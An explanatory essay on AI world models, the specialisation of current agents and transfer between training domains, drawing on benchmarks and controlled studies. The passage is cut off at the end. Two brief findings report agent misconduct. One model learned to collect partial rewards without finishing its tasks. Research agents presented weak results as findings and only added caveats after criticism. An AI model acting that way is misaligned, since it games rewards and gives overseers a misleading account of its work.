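# Why AI agents stay within specialised domains, and whether they can build general models of the world

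## What would it mean for an AI agent to have a general model of the world?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps. It observes its environment, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. The environment can be a house, a video game, a web browser or a folder of program code. Agents now write software, play board games better than any person and pick goods in warehouses. A common criticism is that each agent works only in its own domain, meaning a family of tasks that share rules, inputs and a way of judging success. Critics usually explain this by saying that agents learn habits that work in one domain and never turn their experience into a model of the world that they could use in another.

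That explanation is hard to assess because researchers use "model of the world" in several senses and the criticism contains more than one claim.

### A robot in a three-room flat

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a flat whose kitchen, hall and bedroom lie in a row, with a door between the hall and the bedroom. The robot can move left, move right, open or shut the door, and grasp. The state of the environment is everything about it at a given moment that affects what happens next. In this example, the state consists of the robot's room (three possibilities), the cup's place (one of three rooms, or the robot's gripper) and the door's position (open or shut), so there are 24 possible states. The robot's camera shows only the room it is in, so an observation contains less information than the state.

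Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes such situations with a standard piece of mathematics, the partially observable Markov decision process. Two probability rules describe the environment:

- p(next state | state, action): how the flat changes when the robot acts;
- p(observation | state): what the camera shows in each state.

A third rule describes the agent. Its policy, p(action | history, task), is the probability that the robot takes each action, given its task and everything it has observed and done so far.

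The history matters because the robot cannot see the whole flat. Suppose the cup is equally likely to be in the kitchen, the hall or the bedroom. If the robot doesn't find it in the kitchen, the probability rises to one half for each of the other two rooms. If the cup isn't in the hall either, it must be in the bedroom. Engineers call this running estimate a belief state and compute it from the two rules about the environment.

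A policy can work without any such calculation. A robot that starts in the kitchen and follows the policy "grasp if a cup is in view, otherwise move right" will fetch the cup if the door is open. It could acquire this policy by copying demonstrations or by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial-and-error training that makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. But if the door is shut, the robot will drive against it indefinitely.

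A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen, especially the effects of its own actions. In Zhu's notation, it is a learned estimate of p(next observation | history, action). A robot with a good world model can predict that moving right from the hall will achieve nothing while the door is shut, but will work if it opens the door first. It can therefore compare the two plans before it moves.

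If the robot gets a new task, such as shutting the bedroom door, its cup-fetching policy is useless, but its world model still holds because the door works the same way whatever the task. If the robot moves to a flat with five rooms, most of its world model fails too, because the map is wrong. The robot can still use its knowledge that shut doors block the way and that objects stay where someone left them. A general world model would contain enough knowledge of this kind to serve tasks and environments it was not trained on. Generality is a matter of degree, and no model needs to contain everything because, as Zhu points out, a model captures selected properties for a purpose.

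### From Craik to Ha and Schmidhuber

According to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese article on the field, AI researchers usually trace the idea to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries a small-scale model of external reality and of its own possible actions. Craik argued that this model lets a person try out alternatives and prepare a response before an event happens. Other psychologists developed related ideas. *Business World Model* (2026) counts the cognitive maps that Edward Tolman described in 1948 among them, because such a map can be reused for planning and inference, unlike a learned reaction to a stimulus.

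Early AI programs also planned with models, but programmers wrote those models by hand as logical statements. In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system that would learn its own model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that he gave a controller an additional module, the "world model", and trained this module to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

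The design became influential only when Ha and Schmidhuber made it work on video games in *World Models* (2018). Their agent consists of three neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A vision network compresses each frame of the game into a short list of numbers. A memory network uses this list and the agent's action to predict the probabilities of different lists for the next frame. A small controller turns the output of both networks into an action. In a car-racing game, the vision and memory networks together had about 4.8 million weights and the controller had 867, so almost everything the agent had learned was in its world model.

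Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of an agent that acted at random and trained the vision and memory networks on the recordings, without any information about the score. Only the controller's training used the score. With the compressed current frame as its sole input, the controller averaged 632 points, and it missed the track on sharp corners. With the memory network's internal state added, it averaged 906, and the game counts as solved at 900. (Some of the gap reflects how simple the controller was: one extra layer raised the 632 to 788.)

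Their other experiment used a scene from the shooting game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs. They trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's predictions, which they call a dream, and then moved it to the real game. It survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, well above the 750 needed to solve the task. The result depended on how much randomness they added to the predictions. With almost none, the simulated monsters never fired, so the controller survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the dream but 193 in the game, slightly fewer than an agent acting at random. In other runs the controller found ways of moving that made simulated fireballs disappear. A controller trained in a learned model tends to find the model's errors, which are mostly in situations that the recorded experience did not cover.

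*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Ha and Schmidhuber's paper with reviving a 28-year-old architecture at a scale the original could not reach. Their work did not produce a general world model, though. The racing agent coped with unfamiliar tracks, since the game generates a new one for each run. But Ha and Schmidhuber trained a separate world model for Doom and did not test whether anything learned in one game helped in the other.

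### Why the term remains disputed

Since 2018 the term "world model" has spread into fields with different purposes. Zidan and colleagues contrast its narrow meaning in RL research, functions that predict the next state and the reward, with a much wider one, a general-purpose simulator that supports reasoning about causes and about what would have happened otherwise. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of research on robot manipulation, finds that the chip company NVIDIA applies the term to systems that generate video, while other researchers reserve it for systems whose video responds to actions, and a third group focuses on predicting compressed internal codes rather than images. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) limits the term to models of the physical world, which would exclude a perfect model of chess.

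Much of this disagreement is about vocabulary, but there is also a substantive dispute about how much detail a model must keep. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who left Meta to found a company for world models, argues that a person who imagines a glass falling off a table does not predict the position of every shard, and that machines should likewise predict only an abstract summary. Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer 4, an agent with a purpose-built world model of the game Minecraft, doubts that such extreme compression is wise. 蒋's article reports both positions. Neither side has yet shown that its models are rich enough for an agent in an open environment.

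Researchers also disagree about whether a world model has to be a distinct and lasting component. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in *AI and World Models* (2026), requires "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of particular entities, rather like those in a video game's physics engine. But Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* that language models already have a very good world model, though nobody really understands how it works. A language model that keeps no lasting record of who and what is where has no world model by Marcus's definition, but it may well have one by Zhu's, which accepts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports prediction or decisions. Much of the public argument about whether AI "has a world model" depends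 on which definition is used.

According to 蒋, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objects that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, although nobody has established that an internal representation of physical reality would produce general intelligence. *Beyond World Models* (2025) argues that a system could correctly track the state of the world and its changes without understanding them as a person does. *A Step Toward World Models* finds that all the competing definitions share the idea of an internal representation of how an environment changes and how actions affect it, which a system can use to make predictions. Neither objection undermines this shared definition, which is enough for asking whether an agent's model is general.

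### How developers build a language-model agent

The agents that attract most attention today are built around a large language model, rather than Ha and Schmidhuber's three parts. This model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights to improve its predictions of the next token. They then refine it on selected examples and apply RL, which requires tasks with results they can score, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training changes its weights so that the kinds of action found in successful attempts become more likely.

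After that the weights normally stay fixed. Scientific American points out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 says the model "does not learn from experience". Any new information a deployed agent gathers has to fit into its context window, the limited amount of text or other input that the model can take into account at once. Within that window the agent can adapt a great deal. A model shown a few sentences in an invented code, along with their translations, may translate the next one correctly although no weight has changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it ends when the material leaves the window.

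A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. To repair a faulty program, for example, the harness gives the model the task and a list of files. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the context window, and the two repeat this cycle. When the window fills up, the harness has to shorten the record or store notes in a file for later use. In the terms used for the robot, each command is an action, its output is an observation, and the contents of the window are as much of the history as the agent still has. A test score measures a model and its harness together, because the same weights can do much better or worse when the software that manages the notes changes.

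A world model may develop in this process even if nobody builds one as a separate part, because text from the internet is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences. Zhu shows that the link between prediction and world models is more direct when an agent's experience is written as a single sequence of task, observation, action, observation, action and so on. A network that learns to predict the next item in this sequence learns a policy where that item is an action and a world model where it is an observation, so one training objective covers both. Zhu cautions that a network that produces plausible sequences may still predict badly when someone intervenes in an unfamiliar way, or when it has to predict many steps ahead.

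### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that the usual method of measuring skill at a task cannot show whether a system is general. Developers can obtain almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Chess programs, for example, play better than any person but can do nothing else. So he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the new situations differ from the old ones. If two robots succeed equally often in unfamiliar flats, but one practised in ten flats and the other in ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

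Chollet also distinguishes levels of generalisation. A program with a written instruction for each of the 24 states of the flat does not generalise at all, because it never meets anything new. A system with local generalisation can handle new cases of a familiar kind, such as a cup in an unusual spot in a flat much like those used in training. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the developer did not foresee. A household robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would have it. A system with extreme generalisation can handle tasks that have only an abstract resemblance to anything it has met before, as people sometimes do. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent generalises locally, because it drives on new tracks in a familiar game.

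The ARC Prize foundation maintains puzzle benchmarks based on Chollet's definition, and it defines artificial general intelligence as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. Its latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, places agents in unfamiliar interactive environments. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this approach risks tying intelligence to one class of abstract puzzle, so that a benchmark would measure little besides aptitude for those puzzles. This is a fair criticism of the tests, but less so of the definition, which does not prescribe a range of tasks. The definition also does not specify how a system learns efficiently. A general world model is one plausible explanation of why a system learns new skills quickly, but fast learning does not prove that the system has one.

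### Three claims that critics run together

People who say that AI agents stay within specialised domains may mean that agents perform well only in some domains, that developers train them only for some domains, or that agents' internal representations do not carry over from one domain to another. An experiment can settle one of these claims without settling the others.

Testing the claim about performance requires running the same agent in many domains, comparing it with people, and using a harness that gives no special help in any one domain. Such tests establish where an agent fails but not why. The robot may fail in a new flat because its model of doors is wrong, or only because the new owner mounted its camera too low.

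Evidence for the claim that agents are trained narrowly would come from developers' records of which texts they used, which tasks they set and what they rewarded. Developers may train agents narrowly because of costs and customer demand. If narrow training fully explained narrow performance, developers could widen an agent's range by adding domains to its training, and there would be no deeper limit to explain.

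The claim about representation is the most serious of these, and it needs controlled experiments. A researcher can train a system in one domain, test it in another and compare it with an otherwise identical system that lacked the earlier training. Transfer, the use in one domain of something learned in another, would show up as a difference between the two systems. A researcher can also change a single rule of a familiar environment, say by making the bedroom door open only when the kitchen door is shut, and check whether the agent revises every plan that depends on it. A third method is to examine the network's internal activity for a representation of the state.

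One of these claims can be true of the robot while another is false. After practising in ten thousand flats, it might succeed in nearly every home in a city, so the claim about performance would be false within that range. But each success might depend on a close resemblance to some flat in the training set, in which case the robot's knowledge would not extend to an office or a ship. If a robot practised in a single flat and then succeeded in a hundred others, the claim about narrow training would be true of it, but its success would be strong evidence against the claim about representation. Such evidence is especially hard to obtain for language models, because pretraining covers so much text that researchers can seldom be sure it excluded a supposedly new domain.

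## How specialised are today's agents, and how far does training in one domain carry over to others?

In the 2010s, the best-known AI agents each worked in one domain. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind used the same learning method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so the chess network could not play Go. Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, handled about 600 tasks with a single set of weights. It played Atari games, captioned images, held conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. But Gato learned mostly by imitating recordings of specialist agents, so its abilities were largely limited to the tasks in those recordings.

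Even after language models had become the basis of most agents, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *NGENT*, wrote that agents "remain confined to narrow domains". They argued that an agent that excelled at coding might do badly at other work, even if it ran on a top model of the time such as OpenAI's o1. This no longer describes the leading models of 2026. In its launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company lists results for one model in mathematics, software engineering, biology, web research and the operation of desktop programs. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 74.1% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. (These are the developer's own figures.)

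Agents' abilities are still uneven across domains. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a science benchmark, but these percentages aren't directly comparable because each test's designers choose its difficulty. Comparing two models on the same tests is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 83.0% to 73.2% on FrontierMath but lost by 52.6% to 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. If one general ability determined every score, the same model should have won both times.

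### Long office tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes a benchmark of the same name with 108 long computer tasks. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding receipts in an email account, matching them with bank records and filling in an old-fashioned web form. A new email that changes the claim may arrive halfway through. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

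The benchmark's designers divided each task into checkpoints, 27 on average, so an agent gets a score s between 0 and 1 for each task. *RSIAgent* (2026) spells out the two ways of combining these scores over N tasks:

- partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N;
- full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N.

An agent that earned 90% of the credit on every task would have a partial score of 90% and a full-completion rate of zero. In the original tests, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. The full-completion rate fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. On the first version of OSWorld, whose median task takes a person about two minutes, the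 same generation of agents scored around 80%.

Astra has since scored 72.6%, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are partial scores from a later release of the benchmark, and they cover only the 82 tasks that work without internet access. They suggest a real improvement over Opus 4.8's 54.8%, although the conditions differ. They can't be compared with Opus 4.8's 20.6%, and OpenAI's table doesn't give the share of tasks that Astra finished.

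The failures in the original tests had little to do with particular programs. The agents clicked, typed and wrote code competently. They went wrong when they had to infer something the instructions left out, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting records or notice that the situation had changed. Like the robot in the flat, they needed to keep an estimate of the parts of the state they could not see, and they did this poorly. They also spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from and repairing mistakes. So part of what looks like specialisation is a general weakness at long tasks, at least in the models of early 2026.

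### Engineering and judgment in AI research

A similar unevenness can appear inside a single field. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional computing credit and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

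The agents did all the engineering without human help, but human reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed lines of research close to the authors' own. They tested these ideas on small datasets, some of which they had made up themselves, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections before the human reviewers did. The agents responded by adding caveats and kept the same design.

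Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all of the same failures, so a fault in one harness is a less likely explanation. Stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues also point to experiments in which agents beat human experts at AI research tasks with a measurable target, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The agents therefore succeeded at AI research when a program could score the result but failed when someone had to judge its quality.

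### Why reinforcement learning favours answers that a program can check

The way developers use RL gives a reason to expect this pattern. Take a maths problem with a known answer. The training software has the model write several solutions, say 16. It extracts the final answer from each one, compares it with the known answer and awards a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, set out the next step in GRPO, a widely used method:

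advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 solutions are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

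This procedure needs a large number of verdicts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used 512 problems with 16 solutions each, or 8,192 verdicts for a single training step. A program can deliver these quickly, whereas Kirgis and colleagues report that a proper expert review of one agent's paper takes days.

Domains differ in how easily a program can check an answer. For mathematics, logic puzzles and questions about tables, Cheng and colleagues matched the final answer against a reference. For code, they ran the program and gave a reward only if it passed every test. A correct science answer can be worded in many ways, so they used a small language model to judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference. A research plan or an essay has no reference answer.

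Developers can use reinforcement learning (RL) on open-ended tasks by scoring answers with a reward model, a network that estimates how good people would find them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared this approach with using an automatic checker, in small language models. RL on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on maths problems with checked answers. Training with an automatic checker soon stopped improving open-ended answers, which needed a reward model. RL can therefore work in domains where answers can't be checked automatically, but the reward is less reliable there, because a reward model has the biases of the preferences it learned from and training against it can amplify them.

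### A new practice environment for each domain

To practise a task, an agent needs an environment that responds to its actions, restarts from the same state for every attempt and includes a program that grades the outcome. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, started with 430 office tasks that use spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsers. They discarded 27 that relied on outside services with usage limits or did not run reliably.

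Their starting model succeeded so rarely that it would have learned almost nothing from rewards for full success. They therefore first trained it on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, then gave partial credit during RL. An earlier reward scored portions of an attempt separately, and the model learned to collect those rewards without finishing the task.

Liu and colleagues add that simulated environments are expensive to build, and may be impossible to build for companies' private systems. Records of real use are a poor substitute because they usually contain only one attempt at each request, made by an older version of the model, while RL compares many attempts by the current version.

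The computer scientist Andrew Ng takes this labour as evidence that language models are limited in their generality. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he accepts that they are far more general than earlier systems that predicted house prices or played one game, because the public web covers so many topics. But developers have now used nearly all the open text on the web. To make a model do well in a particular area of medicine or finance, they collect or generate data for that area. To teach it to use a web browser, they build many "RL gyms" in which it practises a narrow set of tasks. People read and practise far less, yet they cope with a wider range of tasks. Ng concludes that progress is piecemeal, though he expects it to remain rapid.

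OpenAI attributes Astra's office skills partly to "targeted training for professional environments", which fits his description. But a company with lawyers among its customers would probably pay to train its model on legal documents even if training on code had already improved the model's legal work a good deal. Only controlled studies can establish how much training in one domain improves performance in another.

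### What mathematics training does for other abilities

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 published models that do well in mathematics and found that most had not improved in other domains. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems. They trained one copy using RL with a reward for the right answer, and another using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts, here correct worked solutions by a larger model.

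| Test (scores in %) | Before training | After RL | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

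Fine-tuning and RL both taught the model mathematics, and both helped with science and planning. Fine-tuning made it worse at programming and following instructions, while RL preserved or improved those skills. Huan and colleagues also found that RL changed the model's internal activity and choice of words less than fine-tuning did. A plausible reason is that RL works on the model's own attempts, while fine-tuning trains it to imitate someone else's text. How far a skill carries over therefore depends on the training method as well as the subject.

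Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. A base model has not been trained to answer questions in the expected form, and this model's score of 10% on simple questions about a conversation suggests that it often failed to do so. Any RL that taught it to finish with a clear answer could have raised its scores.

To guard against this problem, Cheng and colleagues trained each model until its accuracy levelled off, and repeated the experiment on a larger model that was better at following instructions from the start. They used 3,000 problems from each of six domains, trained a separate model on each set and tested every model on all six domains. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training in almost any domain. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" improved little unless the model had trained on problems of the same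 kind.

They suggest that pretraining had covered mathematics, code and science thoroughly, so RL in any domain made the model better at using knowledge it already had. They did not inspect the pretraining data, so this is a hypothesis, but it fits their results on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house. Their small model, trained on all six domains, scored 39.4% on these puzzles. Three comparable models that other groups had trained on mathematics or on science and technology scored 1% or less.

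If the explanation is right, much of the apparent transfer into mathematics or science comes from training that draws out knowledge the model already had. Simulation is the closest of the six domains to world modelling, or predicting how an environment will behave. Its tasks require a model to predict what a piece of code will output, or infer what input it received, without running it. Training in the other domains did little to improve performance on these tasks.

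Training on harder problems did not carry over better to other domains either. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the difficult maths problems for training, the score on the AIME 2024 maths test rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

### Moving agents between environments

All of these tests consist of single questions. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with agents that act over many steps. They trained each small language model in one of five environments: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household or a grid of rooms. They then tested each agent in all five.

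The agents generalised well to harder tasks in the same environment but gained little in other environments. A model that practised only on the easy shopping tasks improved from 17.4% to 77.5% on the hard ones. Training the larger of the two models raised its score by an average of 41 points in the environment where it practised and 3.4 points in the other four. The effect on other environments varied widely. Practice with the search engine raised the shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Practice in the grid of rooms lowered the shopping score to 10.3. That environment lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on the list, so its failure in the shop was at least partly due to a change of interface.

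Training in a dissimilar environment can prepare an agent better for a new one than training in a similar environment. Liu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model in four environments. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared it better for a simulated science laboratory than a simulated household did, although the household and the laboratory involve similar actions. They attribute this to how much information the agent has to sift in the training environment and how much planning the tasks there need.

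Four environments are too few to establish such a rule. Their follow-up experiment is stronger evidence for the part of the rule about information, because they changed only that property. When they added irrelevant details to what the agent observed during training, it performed better in other environments. An agent that has to find the relevant facts among distractions is presumably less able to rely on the quirks of one environment. *Gym-V* (2026), a study of visual puzzles and games, describes the opposite outcome, in which training teaches a default strategy that works in one game and is wrong in the next.

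The most favourable result comes from Mehta and colleagues, who trained a much larger model, with 122 billion parameters, on 363 of their office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. Its score rose from 10.0% to 27.5% on new office tasks of the same kind, from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model also ran a formal test of its code in 73% of tasks, up from 38%, and added about a quarter as many lines as before. Office tasks can teach an agent to check its work before it stops, which is also useful in programming.

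This was a single training run by a company with a commercial interest in the result. The office tasks also included work in a command-line terminal, so the kind of work in Terminal-Bench 2 was not entirely new to the model. The model first learned from another model's successful attempts, so it may have picked up careful habits by imitation, with RL adding little. Even so, memorising office routines would not easily explain the gain on software problems.

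### Do scores that rise together show transfer?

People who think that models have a general ability can point to their scores across benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has found that a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. OpenAI's table shows the same tendency between generations. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every capability test that has scores for both, in fields as different as medicine, computer security and the transcription of sheet music.

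Transfer would produce this pattern, but so would broad training. If a developer trains a model in ten domains and doubles the practice in each for the next version, all ten scores will probably rise, even if nothing learned in one domain helps in another. A larger network that learns every subject better would have the same effect. The improvements from Sol to Astra were also very unequal. Astra gained only 0.4 points on LifeSciBench, a life-science test, but 42 points on Terminal-Bench Science. OpenAI may have worked harder on some domains than on others, though a test on which both models were already near their limit would also show a small gain. Outsiders can't separate these explanations without knowing what went into the training.

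The controlled studies can separate the two, and support both to some degree. In Mehta and colleagues' experiment, the gain on SWE-Bench Pro was about a third of the gain on new office tasks. In Xi and colleagues' experiment, the gain in unfamiliar environments was about a twelfth of the gain in the practised one. Mehta and colleagues' model may transfer more because it is larger, or because it practised 27 categories of task instead of a single environment. Nobody has yet varied these factors separately.

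Training on more domains helps. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture of all six domains matched, and sometimes beat, models trained on each domain alone. Something similar seems to hold for robots. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), practice on one task made a robot's control model worse with unfamiliar objects, while practice on many tasks made it better. Developers can therefore widen an agent's range by adding domains, as long as they can build the environments and grade the results. If a customer's work resembles the training tasks, it doesn't matter whether the agent learned its skill from those tasks or transferred it from other domains. Transfer matters for work that nobody has built a practice environment for, and there the agent studies have so far measured average gains of only a few percentage points.

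## Does an agent need a world model to succeed at many different goals?

The agents that Xi and colleagues trained may have gained little in new environments because they had learned only habits. But habits might not be enough even in one environment if an agent had to pursue many different goals there.

In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that an agent needs no model because the world is its own best model. An agent that keeps sensing its surroundings can look at the world instead of consulting an internal copy, so all intelligent behaviour could come from a continuous loop of perception and action. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues accept that later agents largely support Brooks's view, and cite Gato, which has no separate world model, as an example. But they prove that an agent can't be good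 at a wide enough range of multi-step goals unless its policy contains an accurate model of its environment.

### What the theorem assumes and what it guarantees

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent must see the whole state, and the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state must never change. Every state must also be reachable from every other. The robot's flat would qualify if it had a camera in every room and the robot could put the cup down again after grasping it, but not if the cup could break permanently.

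A simple goal is to bring about some state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals that the agent must complete in order, and an either-or goal lets the agent choose between sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence, so "fetch the cup, then shut the door" has a depth of 2.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, compares it with the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

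agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

If the best possible agent could fetch the cup 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must fetch it at least 60% of the time. Researchers call this guarantee a regret bound.

For any agent that meets this condition, a researcher can compute an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the agent's policy alone, and

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

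The error shrinks as the agent becomes more competent or handles longer goals. For a transition with P = 0.7 and an agent with δ = 0, the error bound is 0.14 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. For an agent with δ = 0.5, the bounds are 0.20 and 0.06. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than this formula suggests, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door jams once in a hundred attempts, the bound at depth 201 is about 0.01, which is as large as the probability itself. An agent could meet the theorem's condition without having learned that the door ever jams.

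### How to read a probability off the agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove the theorem by describing a procedure that extracts the model. It amounts to offering the agent a series of bets.

Suppose the bedroom door sticks, so that the action "open" works 70% of the time. A researcher wants to work out this figure from the robot's policy. The robot starts in the kitchen, where "open" and "move left" have no effect, so the researcher can use these actions as signals.

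1. The researcher picks a number of attempts, say 10, and a threshold k.
2. The researcher gives the robot an either-or goal. It can choose "open" as its first action and then succeed in opening the door at most k times in 10 attempts, or it can choose "move left" first and then succeed more than k times. Between attempts it shuts the door and returns to its place, with no time limit.
3. The researcher notes which action the robot chooses first. It doesn't need to carry out the rest.
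4. The researcher repeats the question with a higher k until the robot's first action changes from "move left" to "open".

The robot can't influence how often the door sticks. Its only real decision is which half of the goal to pursue, and the better choice depends on the probability the researcher wants to find.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first action |
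|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | move left |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | move left |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | open |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | open |

The best possible agent switches at k = 7, and 7/10 gives the right answer, 0.7. The published algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point, which gives 0.65, but the difference disappears as the number of attempts grows. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt adds two steps (going to the door and trying it, then getting a particular result) and the signal at the start adds one more.

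An agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse option as long as its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could therefore switch as early as 6, since 35% is more than half of 65%, or as late as 8, but no later, because 15% is less than half of 85%. The estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8. With 100 attempts, the same agent would have to switch between 68 and 72, because the share of successes varies less in a longer series. Longer goals therefore reveal a more accurate model even when the agent is no more competent.

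Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete model. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error was 0.17 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of random experience and faced goals of depth 10. It was 0.03 for agents that had learned from 10,000 steps and faced goals of depth 200 or more. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover them, but the procedure still worked. Because the agents planned with an explicit model from the start, the experiment tested the extraction procedure but couldn't establish whether agents without a built-in model acquire one.

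### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

The theorem does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the next step. A robot that has to open a door in one step only needs to know that "open" is more likely to work than any other action. It will make the same choice whether "open" works 70% of the time or 5%.

Either-or goals don't help here. "Have the door open or be in the kitchen at the next step" describes a larger set of acceptable states, and the agent again picks the action with the best chance of reaching one of them. The researcher can use its choices to rank the actions, but not to measure any probability. The bets on ten attempts do allow this, because they compare the door's success rate with a threshold that the researcher can move.

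Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent for one-step goals reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. Any choices it makes would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects.

The "good regulator" theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, proves less than it seems to, according to Richens and colleagues. It is stated as a broader claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They say it shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that involves no chance. Such a policy counts as a model under the theorem even if it prescribes the same action in every state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, connects this weakness with one-step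 goals. A constant policy can be good enough for immediate control, but it fails once an agent has to coordinate several steps.

### Agents that act at random or do well only on average

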